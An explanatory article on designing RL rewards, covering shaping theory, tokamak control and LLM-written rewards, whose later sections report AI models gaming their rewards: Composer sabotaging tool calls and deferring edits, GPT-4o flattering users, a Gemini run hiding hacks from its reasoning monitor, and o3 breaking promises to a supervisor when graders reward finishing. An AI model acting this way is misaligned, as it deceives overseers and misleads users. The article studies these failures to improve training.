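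This reward deliberately differs from the real goal, which is the total of *Q* over the trial. The algorithm learned from *Q* − *C*, but Trella and colleagues judged it by *Q* alone. That avoids the confusion Knox and colleagues found in the driving papers, where nobody separated the goal from the hints. The weak point is the size of *C*. The team tuned ξ₁ and ξ₂ in a simulator built from earlier brushing records of people who had received no messages, so the simulated annoyance was an assumption that only the trial could test.

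### Comparing the reward's ranking with a person's

People who cannot state reward weights can often say which of two outcomes they prefer. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh et al., 2025) uses such preferences to test a reward function. In one example, a car earns 10 points for a successful trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A policy that succeeds 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so this reward function ranks it above staying parked.

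| Behaviour | Return | Rank by reward | Rank by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always succeeds | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Succeeds 90%, crashes 10% | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Stays parked | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Always crashes | −50 | 4 | 4 |

The rankings agree on five of the six possible pairs and disagree on one, so Kendall's tau is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. That sounds fairly good, but the one disagreement is about whether a car that crashes on every tenth trip should drive at all. The score is useful for comparing versions of a reward, but it cannot show how serious each disagreement is. A team can use the following procedure:

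1. Collect about a dozen varied behaviours, including good ones, bad ones, doing nothing, and risky ones that usually succeed. They can come from recordings, simulations or partly trained policies.
2. Ask someone who knows the task to rank them without seeing the reward's scores.
3. Calculate each behaviour's return, using the discount factor planned for training.
4. Examine every pair on which the rankings disagree, and find out whether the reward has a wrong weight, lacks a term or counts something twice. Sometimes the person will decide that their own ranking was wrong.
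5. Correct the reward and repeat the comparison with some new behaviours.

In the example, a crash penalty of more than 90 points would give the parked car a higher score than the one that crashes on a tenth of its trips. But with a penalty just over 90, a car that crashes on one trip in a thousand would still score higher than the parked car. The penalty would have to exceed 9,990 points for that car to score lower, so the sample should include crash risks close to the highest that people would accept.

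A dozen behaviours may be enough for a small task. On the grid with food and water, Muslimani and colleagues found that scores from 12 behaviours closely matched scores from 1,200. The choice of situations also matters, and the obviously difficult ones don't always reveal the most. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a driving simulation in which a reward led to a crash on a nearly empty road with only two other cars.

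Small experiments suggest that the comparison helps. When 11 practitioners chose between pairs of rewards for the grid task, they picked the one that trained better policies 65% of the time without the agreement score and 93% of the time with it. In a later study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), another 11 practitioners set eight reward weights for landing a simulated spacecraft. The resulting policies landed on the pad 63% of the time when the designers had seen the score and 20% when they hadn't. But only five designers worked without the score, and the reported spread implies that one designer's policies landed almost every time and the other four's almost never. One more designer with similar results to the first would have doubled the group's average. The score didn't save much work. Designers who saw it changed their weights 44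 times on average, compared with 50 for the others.

The comparison can only reveal faults that affect the behaviours in the sample. A trained policy may earn reward in a way that nobody thought to include, so the team should add its behaviour to the sample and rank everything again.

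## Reward shaping: theory and a worked case from plasma control

A reward function can rank every behaviour correctly and still be hard to learn from. This often happens with sparse rewards, which are zero except at rare events such as reaching a goal. Suppose a robot has to make ten correct moves in a row and has four options each time. If it starts by choosing at random, it will succeed about once in a million attempts. Every other attempt scores zero, so the learning algorithm can't distinguish a near miss from any other failure.

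Reward shaping means changing a reward so that the desired behaviour is easier to learn. Loon's reward, for example, rose gradually as a balloon approached its station. Shaping can let an agent learn a task it otherwise could not, but it can also teach the wrong behaviour.

### Bonuses for going in circles

In a well-known early case, *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a policy to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), quote their account of the first attempts, in which they rewarded riding towards the goal but did not penalise riding away from it. The bicycle rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe a similar problem, in which a robot footballer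 that gets a bonus for touching the ball may vibrate against it and never try to score.

Some invented numbers show why circling pays. A bicycle starts 100 metres from its goal. It earns 1 point for each metre it gets closer and 100 points on arrival, so riding straight there earns 200. One lap of a circle takes it from 100 metres away to 60 and back:

| Part of the lap | Bonus for approaching only | Bonus for approaching, equal charge for retreating |
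|---|---|---|
| 100 m to 80 m | +20 | +20 |
| 80 m to 60 m | +20 | +20 |
| 60 m to 80 m | 0 | −20 |
| 80 m to 100 m | 0 | −20 |
| Whole lap | +40 | 0 |

With the first bonus, six laps earn 240 points, more than arriving does. With the second, the bicycle gains nothing by circling.

### The shaping theorem

The second bonus is an example of potential-based shaping. The designer chooses a potential function Φ, which gives each state a number for how promising it is. Here Φ is the distance to the goal with a minus sign in front. When an action leads from state *s* to state *s′*, the learner receives the ordinary reward plus

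*F* = *γ*Φ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*)

where *γ* is the discount factor. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this addition leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Any policy that is best with the bonus is also best without it, and vice versa.

The reason is visible when the bonuses from an episode of *n* steps are added up with their discounts:

[*γ*Φ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + [*γ*²Φ(*s*₂) − *γ*Φ(*s*₁)] + … + [*γ*ⁿΦ(*s*ₙ) − *γ*ⁿ⁻¹Φ(*s*ₙ₋₁)] = *γ*ⁿΦ(*s*ₙ) − Φ(*s*₀)

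Every potential between the first and the last appears in the sum once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel and only the first and last potentials remain, whatever the route between them. Φ(*s*₀) is fixed before the first action, so it does not affect how policies rank.

The remaining term, *γ*ⁿΦ(*s*ₙ), can cause trouble because a policy influences where and when an episode ends. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two exits. One exit earns 100 points and has a potential of 10, while the other earns nothing and has a potential of 1,000. From a starting state with a potential of 0, and with *γ* = 1, the shaped rewards are 110 and 1,000, so the learner learns to take the worthless exit. The remedy is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode ends, including when a time limit cuts it short. The resulting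 bonus can look odd, since a bicycle that runs out of time 60 metres from the goal gets a final 60 points. But the shaping then adds up to 100 points in every episode, whatever the bicycle does, so only the reward for arriving makes a difference.

The discount factor in the formula also matters. Suppose the designer adds the plain difference Φ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*) to the reward but trains with *γ* = 0.99, and each quarter of the lap takes one step. A lap then earns about 0.8 points, because the penalties come after the bonuses and are discounted slightly more, while standing still earns nothing. With the correct formula, a lap and four steps of standing still both earn 3.9. Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal*, the documentation for a set of robot test environments, describes a reward based on the plain difference. The resulting error is usually small compared with the reward for reaching the goal.

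The theorem covers which policy is best but not how quickly training finds it. According to Brown University's slides, a badly chosen potential can waste exploration and slow learning. The ideal potential would be the expected return from each state under the best policy, but nobody knows this in advance, so designers use estimates. For a grid where a move goes in the intended direction at least 80% of the time, Klassen describes an estimate equal to minus the number of squares to the goal, divided by 0.8. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that for several learning algorithms, a potential-based bonus has the same effect as using Φ as the learner's initial estimate of future reward, which experience can later correct.

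### Why most shaping has no guarantee

Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added bonus can make a worse policy optimal in some environment. A different bonus may still be harmless in a particular task, but the designer has to check.

Most rewards in industrial use contain such terms. Many of them, such as penalties for energy use, jerky motion or wear, reflect real goals and are meant to change the best policy, so the theorem does not apply to them. Other terms are meant as hints but are not potential-based. Loon's balloons receive a reward at every step when they are near the station, whereas a potential-based bonus would reward them only for getting nearer. Booth and colleagues describe shaping by trial and error as "typically unsafe" for this reason. The term "shaping" is also used inconsistently. *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement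 Learning Applications* (Ibrahim, Mostafa and colleagues, 2024) describes it in one place as leaving the optimal policy unaltered and in another as adding any incentives or penalties.

Even a valid guarantee about the optimal policy would be of limited use, because training a neural network rarely finds that policy. Two rewards with the same optimal policy can produce very different controllers. For both reasons, designers have to rely on experiments and on checks like those in the previous section.

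### A reward for shaping plasma

A tokamak is a ring-shaped fusion machine that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields. In *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023) trained controllers for the TCV tokamak in Lausanne, building on a controller that Degrave and colleagues published in 2022. The policy reads 92 magnetic and electrical measurements and sets the voltages of 19 coil circuits ten thousand times a second. It learns in a simulator that takes about five hours to simulate one second of plasma, so fruitless exploration wastes a lot of time.

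The reward combines several errors, such as the distance between the plasma's actual and desired boundary. Two thresholds, "good" and "bad", turn each error into a score between 0 and 1:

score = min(1, 2 / (1 + 19ᵘ)), where *u* = (error − good) / (bad − good)

An error at or below "good" scores 1, and an error equal to "bad" scores 0.1. The earlier work set these thresholds at 0.5 and 5 cm for the boundary. Tracey and colleagues compared this loose reward with a narrow one that used 0 and 2.5 cm. The formula gives these scores:

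| Error | Loose reward | Narrow reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 cm | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 cm | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 1 cm | 0.84 | 0.47 |
| 2.5 cm | 0.43 | 0.10 |
| 5 cm | 0.10 | 0.006 |
| 10 cm | 0.004 | 0.00002 |

The loose reward gives the learner no incentive to reduce the error below 0.5 cm. The narrow reward does, but it is nearly the same for errors of 5 cm and 10 cm, so a learner that starts far from the target gets almost no guidance.

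A function called SmoothMax then combines the scores *x*ᵢ, with weights *w*ᵢ, into a single reward:

SmoothMax = Σ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢe^(*αx*ᵢ) / Σ *w*ᵢe^(*αx*ᵢ)

When *α* is 0, this is an ordinary weighted average, but as *α* becomes strongly negative, the worst score dominates. For two equally weighted scores of 0.9 and 0.1, the result is 0.50 with *α* = 0 and 0.11 with *α* = −5. In the second case, raising the lower score to 0.2 increases the reward to 0.22, while raising the higher one to 1.0 brings no gain. A strongly negative *α* therefore keeps the policy from neglecting any one goal, but the reward no longer reflects progress on the others.

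### Results in simulation

In the simpler of two tasks, the controller takes over a plasma that already has the right shape and has to keep it there. Tracey and colleagues trained five policies with each reward. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals:

| Reward | Error in plasma current (%) | Mean shape error (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| Loose (baseline) | 0.353 ± 0.221 | 0.567 ± 0.221 |
| Narrow | 0.238 ± 0.076 | 0.201 ± 0.057 |
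| Gradually narrowing | 0.450 ± 0.321 | 0.490 ± 0.196 |

The narrow reward cut the shape error by 65%. The baseline's error was close to 0.5 cm, where the loose reward stops rising. Since the plasma started in the right shape, the policy didn't have to search for the region where the narrow reward is informative.

The third reward started with a "bad" threshold of 10 cm and tightened it to 2.5 cm over roughly the first 60% of training. It was then identical to the narrow reward, but it did no better than the baseline. Tracey and colleagues suggest two reasons. The first involves the critic, a second network that estimates future reward and guides changes to the policy. While the reward was changing, the critic received different scores for the same states, and the stored experience it learned from still had old scores. The second is that the policy tried fewer unusual actions as training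 went on, so it may have been less able to adapt by the time the reward became demanding. The experiments did not test these explanations separately.

The harder task involves X-points, where the magnetic field that shapes the plasma cancels out and the boundary can cross itself. The controller has to create two of them some distance apart and bring them together, which gives the field a six-armed pattern called a snowflake. Here the narrow thresholds applied to the X-points' positions:

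| Training | Current error (%) | Shape error (cm) | X-point error (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose reward (baseline) | 0.848 ± 1.710 | 1.122 ± 1.460 | 0.669 ± 0.491 |
| Loose, then narrow | 0.717 ± 0.624 | 0.845 ± 0.097 | 0.289 ± 0.027 |
| Narrow from the start | 6.143 ± 4.602 | 4.536 ± 3.268 | 1.199 ± 1.102 |
| Loose, then more of the same | 0.502 ± 0.423 | 0.723 ± 0.159 | 0.541 ± 0.112 |

Policies trained on the narrow reward from the start usually failed to place the second X-point correctly. When it appeared in the wrong place, its score was close to zero and hardly changed with small improvements. SmoothMax made this worse because the X-point score, as the lowest, outweighed any progress on the plasma's shape. The five runs varied so much that the confidence intervals overlap with the baseline's, so an occasional run may have succeeded.

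Starting with the loose reward solved the search problem. By the end of that stage the average X-point error was 0.669 cm, which scores 0.94 on the loose reward and 0.63 on the narrow one, so the policy had much more to gain from the narrow reward. The X-point error fell by 57% from the baseline, but some of that came from longer training. Compared with policies that trained further on the loose reward, the reduction was 47%. Those policies had slightly smaller current and shape errors, so the extra X-point precision may have made those errors worse, though the differences were within the noise.

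Tracey and colleagues did not directly compare a single switch with a gradual change. They tried the gradual schedule only on the simple task, where the policy did not need an easy start, and the single switch only on the snowflake. Their results therefore don't show that a single switch works better, although it does give the critic a fixed reward to learn within each stage.

Changing the training episodes can also help a policy find a difficult goal. On a third task, the score stuck at about 80 out of 100 until the policy learned to form an X-point at the right moment. The team kept the same reward but split the long episode into three shorter ones, so that some training runs began just before the difficult part. The policy then reached a score of 96 in about 10 hours instead of 40.

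### Results on the tokamak

Tracey and colleagues also ran controllers on the machine itself. On the simple task, they compared the mean shape error in centimetres with the simulator's:

| Controller | Simulation | TCV |
|---|---|---|
| Older controller | 0.688 | 1.209 |
| Updated training, loose reward | 0.350 | 0.698 |
| Updated training, narrow reward | 0.178 | 0.863 |

In simulation, the narrow reward halved the error of the updated controller. On the machine, the error started low but grew during the one-second test, and overall it was 24% higher than with the loose reward. The plasma's electrical resistance was near the edge of the range that the simulator had covered, and the researchers suspect that the more precise policy handled this less well. Each controller was tested in only one discharge, so the difference could also be chance. The gain from the narrow reward in simulation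 did not carry over to the machine, which is an example of the sim-to-real gap.

The snowflake task gave a better result. The mean X-point error was 1.74 cm, down from 3.66 cm in an earlier discharge with the older controller, but still more than six times the 0.27 cm measured in simulation. The reward does not account for all of the improvement, because the training software had also changed. On the simple task, the updated version had already reduced the error by 42% with the loose reward. The policy brought the X-points from 34 cm apart to its target of 6.7 cm. The plasma then began to oscillate vertically, and the policy lost control of it 0.58 seconds after taking over. The 1.74 cm error covers only the time before that.

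### Adding goals in stages

Robotics researchers also use stages for the problem that came up with crash penalties in driving, where a full penalty early in training can teach a policy never to move. Freitag, Åkesson and Chehreghani (2026), in *Decoupling Task and Behavior*, divide the reward into a task part and a part for qualities such as smoothness and low effort:

reward = (1 − *w*) × task + *w* × behaviour

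Training starts with *w* = 0. Once the task score stops improving, the program raises *w* to its target. It stores both parts of the reward for every past step, so it can recalculate old rewards with the current weight. The tokamak schedule lacked this feature, and Freitag and colleagues report that reusing old experience is critical for stable training.

On four simulated robot-arm tasks with a target weight of 0.25, training in stages had an average success rate of 97.6%, compared with 62.1% for training on the full reward from the start. For a simulated mobile robot, stages raised the average from 52.4% to 65.8%. At higher weights, success rates on the arm tasks fell with both methods but remained higher with stages. These averages come from only three training runs per setting.

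The order of training doesn't resolve a real conflict between the goals. An earlier version of the work, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions* (2024), reports that some policies learned the task in the first stage and got worse at it in the second. That version also included no tests on physical robots. The tokamak results are a reason to run such tests, because the stage that adds precision or smoothness may fit the policy more closely to the simulator.

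### Rewards written by language models

Language models can now write reward functions as program code. The best-known early system is Eureka, which Ma and colleagues published in 2023. Eureka gave GPT-4 the simulator's code and a description of the task, and GPT-4 proposed several reward functions. Eureka trained a policy with each one, scored the policies with a separate measure of success, and returned the best reward and its training statistics to GPT-4 for revision. After several rounds, the rewards outperformed human-written ones on many simulated tasks.

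In *Text2Touch*, Field, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied this approach to a physical four-fingered robot hand with touch sensors. The hand has to turn an object about three different axes without dropping it, with the palm facing up or down. Eureka's original prompt failed completely with all five language models they tried. Their simulator had more than 70 variables, while the original examples had about ten. Eureka also added a fixed success bonus that could be far too large or too small relative to the rest of the reward. The team listed every variable with its type and let the language model set the size of the bonus and of a penalty for dropping the object. Between 10% and 84% of episodes then succeeded, depending on the language model.

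For each language model, the team generated 100 rewards with this prompt, tested them in short training runs and trained the best one for longer. They then transferred three of the resulting policies to the real hand:

| Author of the reward | Average full rotations | Average time before the trial ended (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 0.99 | 20.0 |
| GPT-4o | 1.18 | 20.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 1.28 | 23.8 |
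| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.37 | 25.1 |

This is good evidence that model-written rewards can work on hardware, because Field and colleagues kept the rest of the training and transfer procedure the same. But the advantage was uneven, as each of the three policies turned objects less far than the human-designed one in two or three of the six combinations of axis and palm direction. The search also depended on a human-written measure, a count of completed partial turns. Counting turns is much easier than measuring whether a robot moves in the intended style.

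Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues (2026), in *ROOT*, studied that harder problem with a four-legged robot. A robot told to trot may earn a high reward by pulling itself along with its front legs and dragging the back ones. Their system shows videos of each trained policy to a model that can interpret them. It also records every reward tried and its result, so the next proposal can build on an earlier partial success.

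In simulation, Eureka scored 79.6% on the trot, on a measure based partly on the timing of the footsteps, but only 0.8% on the canter, a less symmetrical gait. ROOT scored 86.8% on the trot and 70.5% on the canter. ROOT's canter score fell to 19.6% when the record of earlier attempts was removed, and to 1.4% when the videos were removed as well. No system was best on every task, and on a sideways crab walk an older system called Text2Reward scored 65.2% to ROOT's 47.7%. The researchers evaluated one selected policy per system and task, so the results do not show how much the scores would vary if the search were repeated.

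Models that judge video are a weak point in this approach. In the final evaluation, a panel of three such models gave one system's trot 3.94 points out of 5, although it scored 0% on the simulator's measurements. *RoboReward* (2026) reports that such models are far worse at judging robots than at judging text or still images. When people compared videos of ROOT's results with those of the other systems, they preferred ROOT's 51% to 63% of the time, a much smaller advantage than ROOT had in some of the simulator scores.

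Sadikoglu and colleagues then ran the trotting policy on a physical robot, with seven or eight trials for each controller. The policy kept the correct diagonal pattern and had a steadier rhythm than both the manufacturer's controller and a policy trained on a human-designed reward. The manufacturer's controller synchronized the diagonal legs more closely. The trot was one of the gaits that most of the systems had learned well in simulation. The hardware test did not include the canter or the crab walk, on which fewer systems scored well.

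## When models exploit the reward

Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way that the designers did not intend. In 2016, OpenAI published a well-known example, in which it trained an agent on a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course but none for making progress. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, crashing into other boats and catching fire. It never finished the race, but on average it scored about 20% more than human players.

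As with the bicycle that rode in circles, a designer could have predicted this behaviour by comparing the points for one lap of the lagoon with the points for finishing. Such predictions are much harder to make about a language model, because nobody can list all the responses it might write. In reinforcement learning, a language model writes a response to a prompt, a grader scores it, and training makes highly scored responses more likely. The grader may be a program that runs tests, a record of how users reacted, or a reward model, which is a network trained to predict what people prefer. These graders also have faults. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues tested five high-quality reward models and found biases related to length, overconfidence and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), despite earlier work on all three problems.

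### A coding model that avoided bad scores

Cursor makes a code editor with an agent, Composer, that reads files, runs commands and edits code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company trains Composer on the reactions of real users. Cursor releases a version of the model, turns users' responses into rewards, adjusts the model, checks it on benchmark tasks and releases it again. Each cycle takes about five hours.

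Composer opens files and runs commands by writing tool calls, which are instructions in a fixed format. The training software originally discarded every example that contained an invalid call. Composer then learned to write invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail.

Some invented values show why. Suppose a successful attempt earns +1 and a failed one −1. If the chance of success is *p*, an attempt earns on average

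*p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1

When an attempt at a task has a 20% chance of success, its expected reward is −0.6, so training makes such attempts less likely. Because the probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1, other responses become more likely, including broken calls, which never receive a penalty.

Now take 100 tasks, half of them easy (90% success) and half hard (20% success):

| Behaviour | Tasks solved | Total reward if broken calls are discarded | Total reward if broken calls earn −1 |
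|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts every task | 55 | 10 | 10 |
| Breaks the call on hard tasks | 45 | 40 | −10 |

When broken calls are discarded, the recorded reward quadruples while fewer of the users' tasks are solved. Cursor fixed this by including broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call is penalized as much as a failed attempt, the model does better on average by attempting any task it has some chance of solving.

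Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user a question. Part of the reward came from the edits it made, so it received no penalty for code it did not write. This was harder to fix, because a question is sometimes the right response to an unclear request, and a flat penalty for questions would teach the model to guess. But nothing in the original reward limited how often the model asked questions, so the share of responses with edits would have kept falling sharply. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and adjusted the reward function until the editing rate stabilised. Jackson and colleagues do not give the new formula.

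In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and delays fell by 10.3%. These figures cover the whole method of training on live use, so they do not show how much the two fixes contributed. Jackson and colleagues do not specify whether the reward used the same signals as the test. If it did, the test partly measured how well the model had learned to produce those signals.

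Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that began to leave long passages of reasoning in code comments, or to use the terminal for everything and ignore its other tools. The team watched for such habits during training and added reward terms to discourage them when necessary. It also penalised the model for leaving items on its to-do lists unfinished. Each added term can create a new loophole. For example, a model can avoid the to-do penalty by never writing a list.

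### How GPT-4o became a flatterer

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in its ChatGPT service. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened and why the company's checks did not prevent it.

The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

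The weighted sums used for other rewards show how changes that are harmless separately can do this. Suppose the main reward gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while user approval gives them 0.5 and 0.9. The combined scores depend on how much weight approval receives:

| Weight on user approval | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 15% | 0.76 | 0.56 |
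| 30% | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| 45% | 0.67 | 0.68 |

In this example, the candid answer still scores well above the flattering one after any single change that moves 15% of the weight to approval. Three such changes together give the flattering answer the higher score, and training then pushes the model towards flattery. The numbers are invented. OpenAI called its own explanation an early assessment and did not publish a comparison of models trained with and without each change.

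Several checks could have stopped the release:

- OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy.
- In A/B tests, the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. OpenAI's tests of this kind track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so they relied partly on the same signal that the update had added to training.
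- Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. They were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.

OpenAI therefore had to weigh favourable metrics against a vague unease, and released the model because users had responded well. Two days after the rollout finished, it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It has since added sycophancy to its release evaluations and committed to blocking a launch over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good.

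### Are real users harder to fool?

Jackson and colleagues argue that training on live use raises the risk of reward hacking but also makes it easier to catch. In a simulator, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users object when the model does not do what they need, so each attempted hack serves as a kind of bug report.

The GPT-4o case is strong evidence against a general version of this claim, because users' ratings were part of the faulty reward. People may rate a flattering answer highly and be harmed by its advice only later. Programmers are in a better position because code that fails often does so soon after the edit, and Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour. But an edit with a hidden security flaw may stay in the code for months and be counted as a success the whole time.

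Composer's own hacks also happened with real users present. A user who received a broken tool call may well have been annoyed, but the training software discarded the example, so the annoyance did not affect the reward. Jackson and colleagues do say that their argument holds only if the reward truly captures what users want. That condition makes the claim nearly true by definition, and it is difficult to meet.

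Users helped expose the GPT-4o problem within days of the full release. Their feedback seems more useful as complaints that people read and investigate than as scores that go straight into training. But by the time users complain, the fault has already reached the public.

### Goblins

In a much less harmful case, a small reward had wide effects. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and the company investigated its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked for those words to be included. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. This did not seem alarming at the time, but mentions of the creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4.

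The first clue to the cause was that most mentions of goblins came from one of the personalities ChatGPT let users choose. This personality, called "Nerdy", had instructions to be playful with language. It produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. By those figures, Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often, on average, as other responses.

OpenAI then used its coding agent, Codex, to compare the rewards for training responses that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with the rewards for responses to the same task that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the responses with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets. OpenAI does not state how many datasets it examined, but the smallest number that gives this percentage is 21, with higher scores for creature words in 16. If the reward were equally likely to favor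 either kind of response in each dataset, and the datasets were independent, it would favor creature words in at least 16 of 21 datasets about 1.3% of the time.

The reward explained the mentions of goblins in Nerdy responses but not those elsewhere, because it applied only to responses with the Nerdy instructions. The habit had spread beyond those responses. OpenAI tracked how often the words appeared during training, and the frequency rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the instructions.

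The habit of mentioning goblins could also spread through reused outputs. Developers often use responses that a model wrote during reinforcement learning as examples for supervised training. If some of those responses mention goblins, the next model learns the habit directly, even if no reward for it remains. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the supervised training data for GPT-5.5. It also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons used in the same way, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

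OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training. It never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did, and OpenAI had to add an instruction in Codex against mentioning them. The evidence for the origin of the habit is good, because the location, the reward comparison and the training curves are all consistent with that origin. The evidence does not show how much of the spread came from reused outputs. Measuring that would require training a model without them.

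### Penalties that hide the behaviour

Developers can penalise reward hacking whenever a monitor detects it. Monitors often look for signs of cheating in the reasoning that many language models write before they answer. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to this reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

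Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The 61% refers to how often words related to hacking appeared. Over the same period, features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. If actual hacks increased at the same rate, the numbers would look like this:

| | Start of training | End of training |
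|---|---|---|
| Hacks mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Silent hacks | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

Silent hacks would have quadrupled, while hacks the model mentioned would have fallen by only about 10%. Anyone who tracked only the vocabulary would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half.

The run was small and not part of any production model, but Google compared it with a similar run in which the grader could not see the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, so the penalty probably caused the decline. Google cites the case as a reason not to penalise what models write in their reasoning.

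The problem extends beyond written reasoning. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, explain that any monitor makes mistakes, and penalizing the hacks it detects rewards the ones it misses. A monitor that works early in training may therefore stop working later. They propose letting the model learn from the detected hacks instead, but storing what it learns from them in a separate set of adjustable numbers that is deleted after training. In their experiments, this also removed hacks that the monitor could not detect, and the model still learned the intended task. They tested the method only on small models with simple monitors.

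### Does one hack lead to others?

Training that teaches a model to hack its reward might also change its behaviour more widely. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025). They gave a model information about possible hacks, either in its prompt or by training it on artificial documents, and then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training. Once the model trained on the documents had learned to hack, it behaved worse on all six of their tests of misalignment (behaviour that goes against its developers' intentions), including tests of sabotage and cooperation with malicious people.

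Telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable greatly reduced the wider misbehaviour on all the tests. A plausible explanation is that a model that cheats with permission does not also learn to disregard what its developers want. But this remedy does not fix the reward. The experiment also does not show how often models discover hacks on their own, because the researchers supplied the information about them.

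In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a team from the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiments with openly available models and training tasks. The models consistently learned to hack, but they showed severe misalignment only on some tests. Whether hacking leads to wider misalignment therefore seems to depend on the model or the training. The team also tried a common penalty that keeps a model close to its original behaviour. Models trained with it still learned to hack, but in their written reasoning they appeared to be solving the task properly, much as in Google's run.

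### Learning to please the grader

Training can also produce a more general tendency, reward-seeking, in which a model acts on what it expects its grader to reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a user asks for a random odd number, but a stray block of data indicates that a grader rewards even ones, and the model answers 4. Reward-seeking and reward hacking can occur separately. A model may skip difficult tests out of habit, without reasoning about a grader, and a reward-seeker behaves well as long as the grader rewards good behaviour.

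That makes reward-seeking hard to measure, because a model that follows its grader and one that follows its developers behave identically whenever the two agree. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by training two copies of the same model on opposite sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards a feature *f*, such as a certain coding style, while the developers want the opposite. In the other set, the preferences are reversed. The measure is

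grader gap = rate of *f* when the grader rewards *f* − rate of *f* when the grader rewards the opposite

The gap would be positive for a model that followed its grader and negative for one that ignored the grader and followed the developers. The team checked the method on models they had trained to please the user, the grader or the developers. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified which of the three a model had been trained to please every time.

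They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run. In one test, the model promises a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then finds that it needs the tool to finish the task:

| Version of o3 | Promise broken when the grader rewards finishing | Promise broken when the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
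| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended far more on what the grader supposedly rewarded. The gap in coding style also tended to grow during the run, though the trend's strength varied between tests. In a separate experiment, training a different model, gpt-oss-120b, to hack rewards raised its gap on one coding feature from 33 to 86 points.

The o3 run had no safety training, so the figures do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The result also may not hold for other models. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. That study was a project for a training course, and the different model and training run could explain the different result. Still, it is a reason not to assume that reinforcement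 learning always increases reward-seeking.

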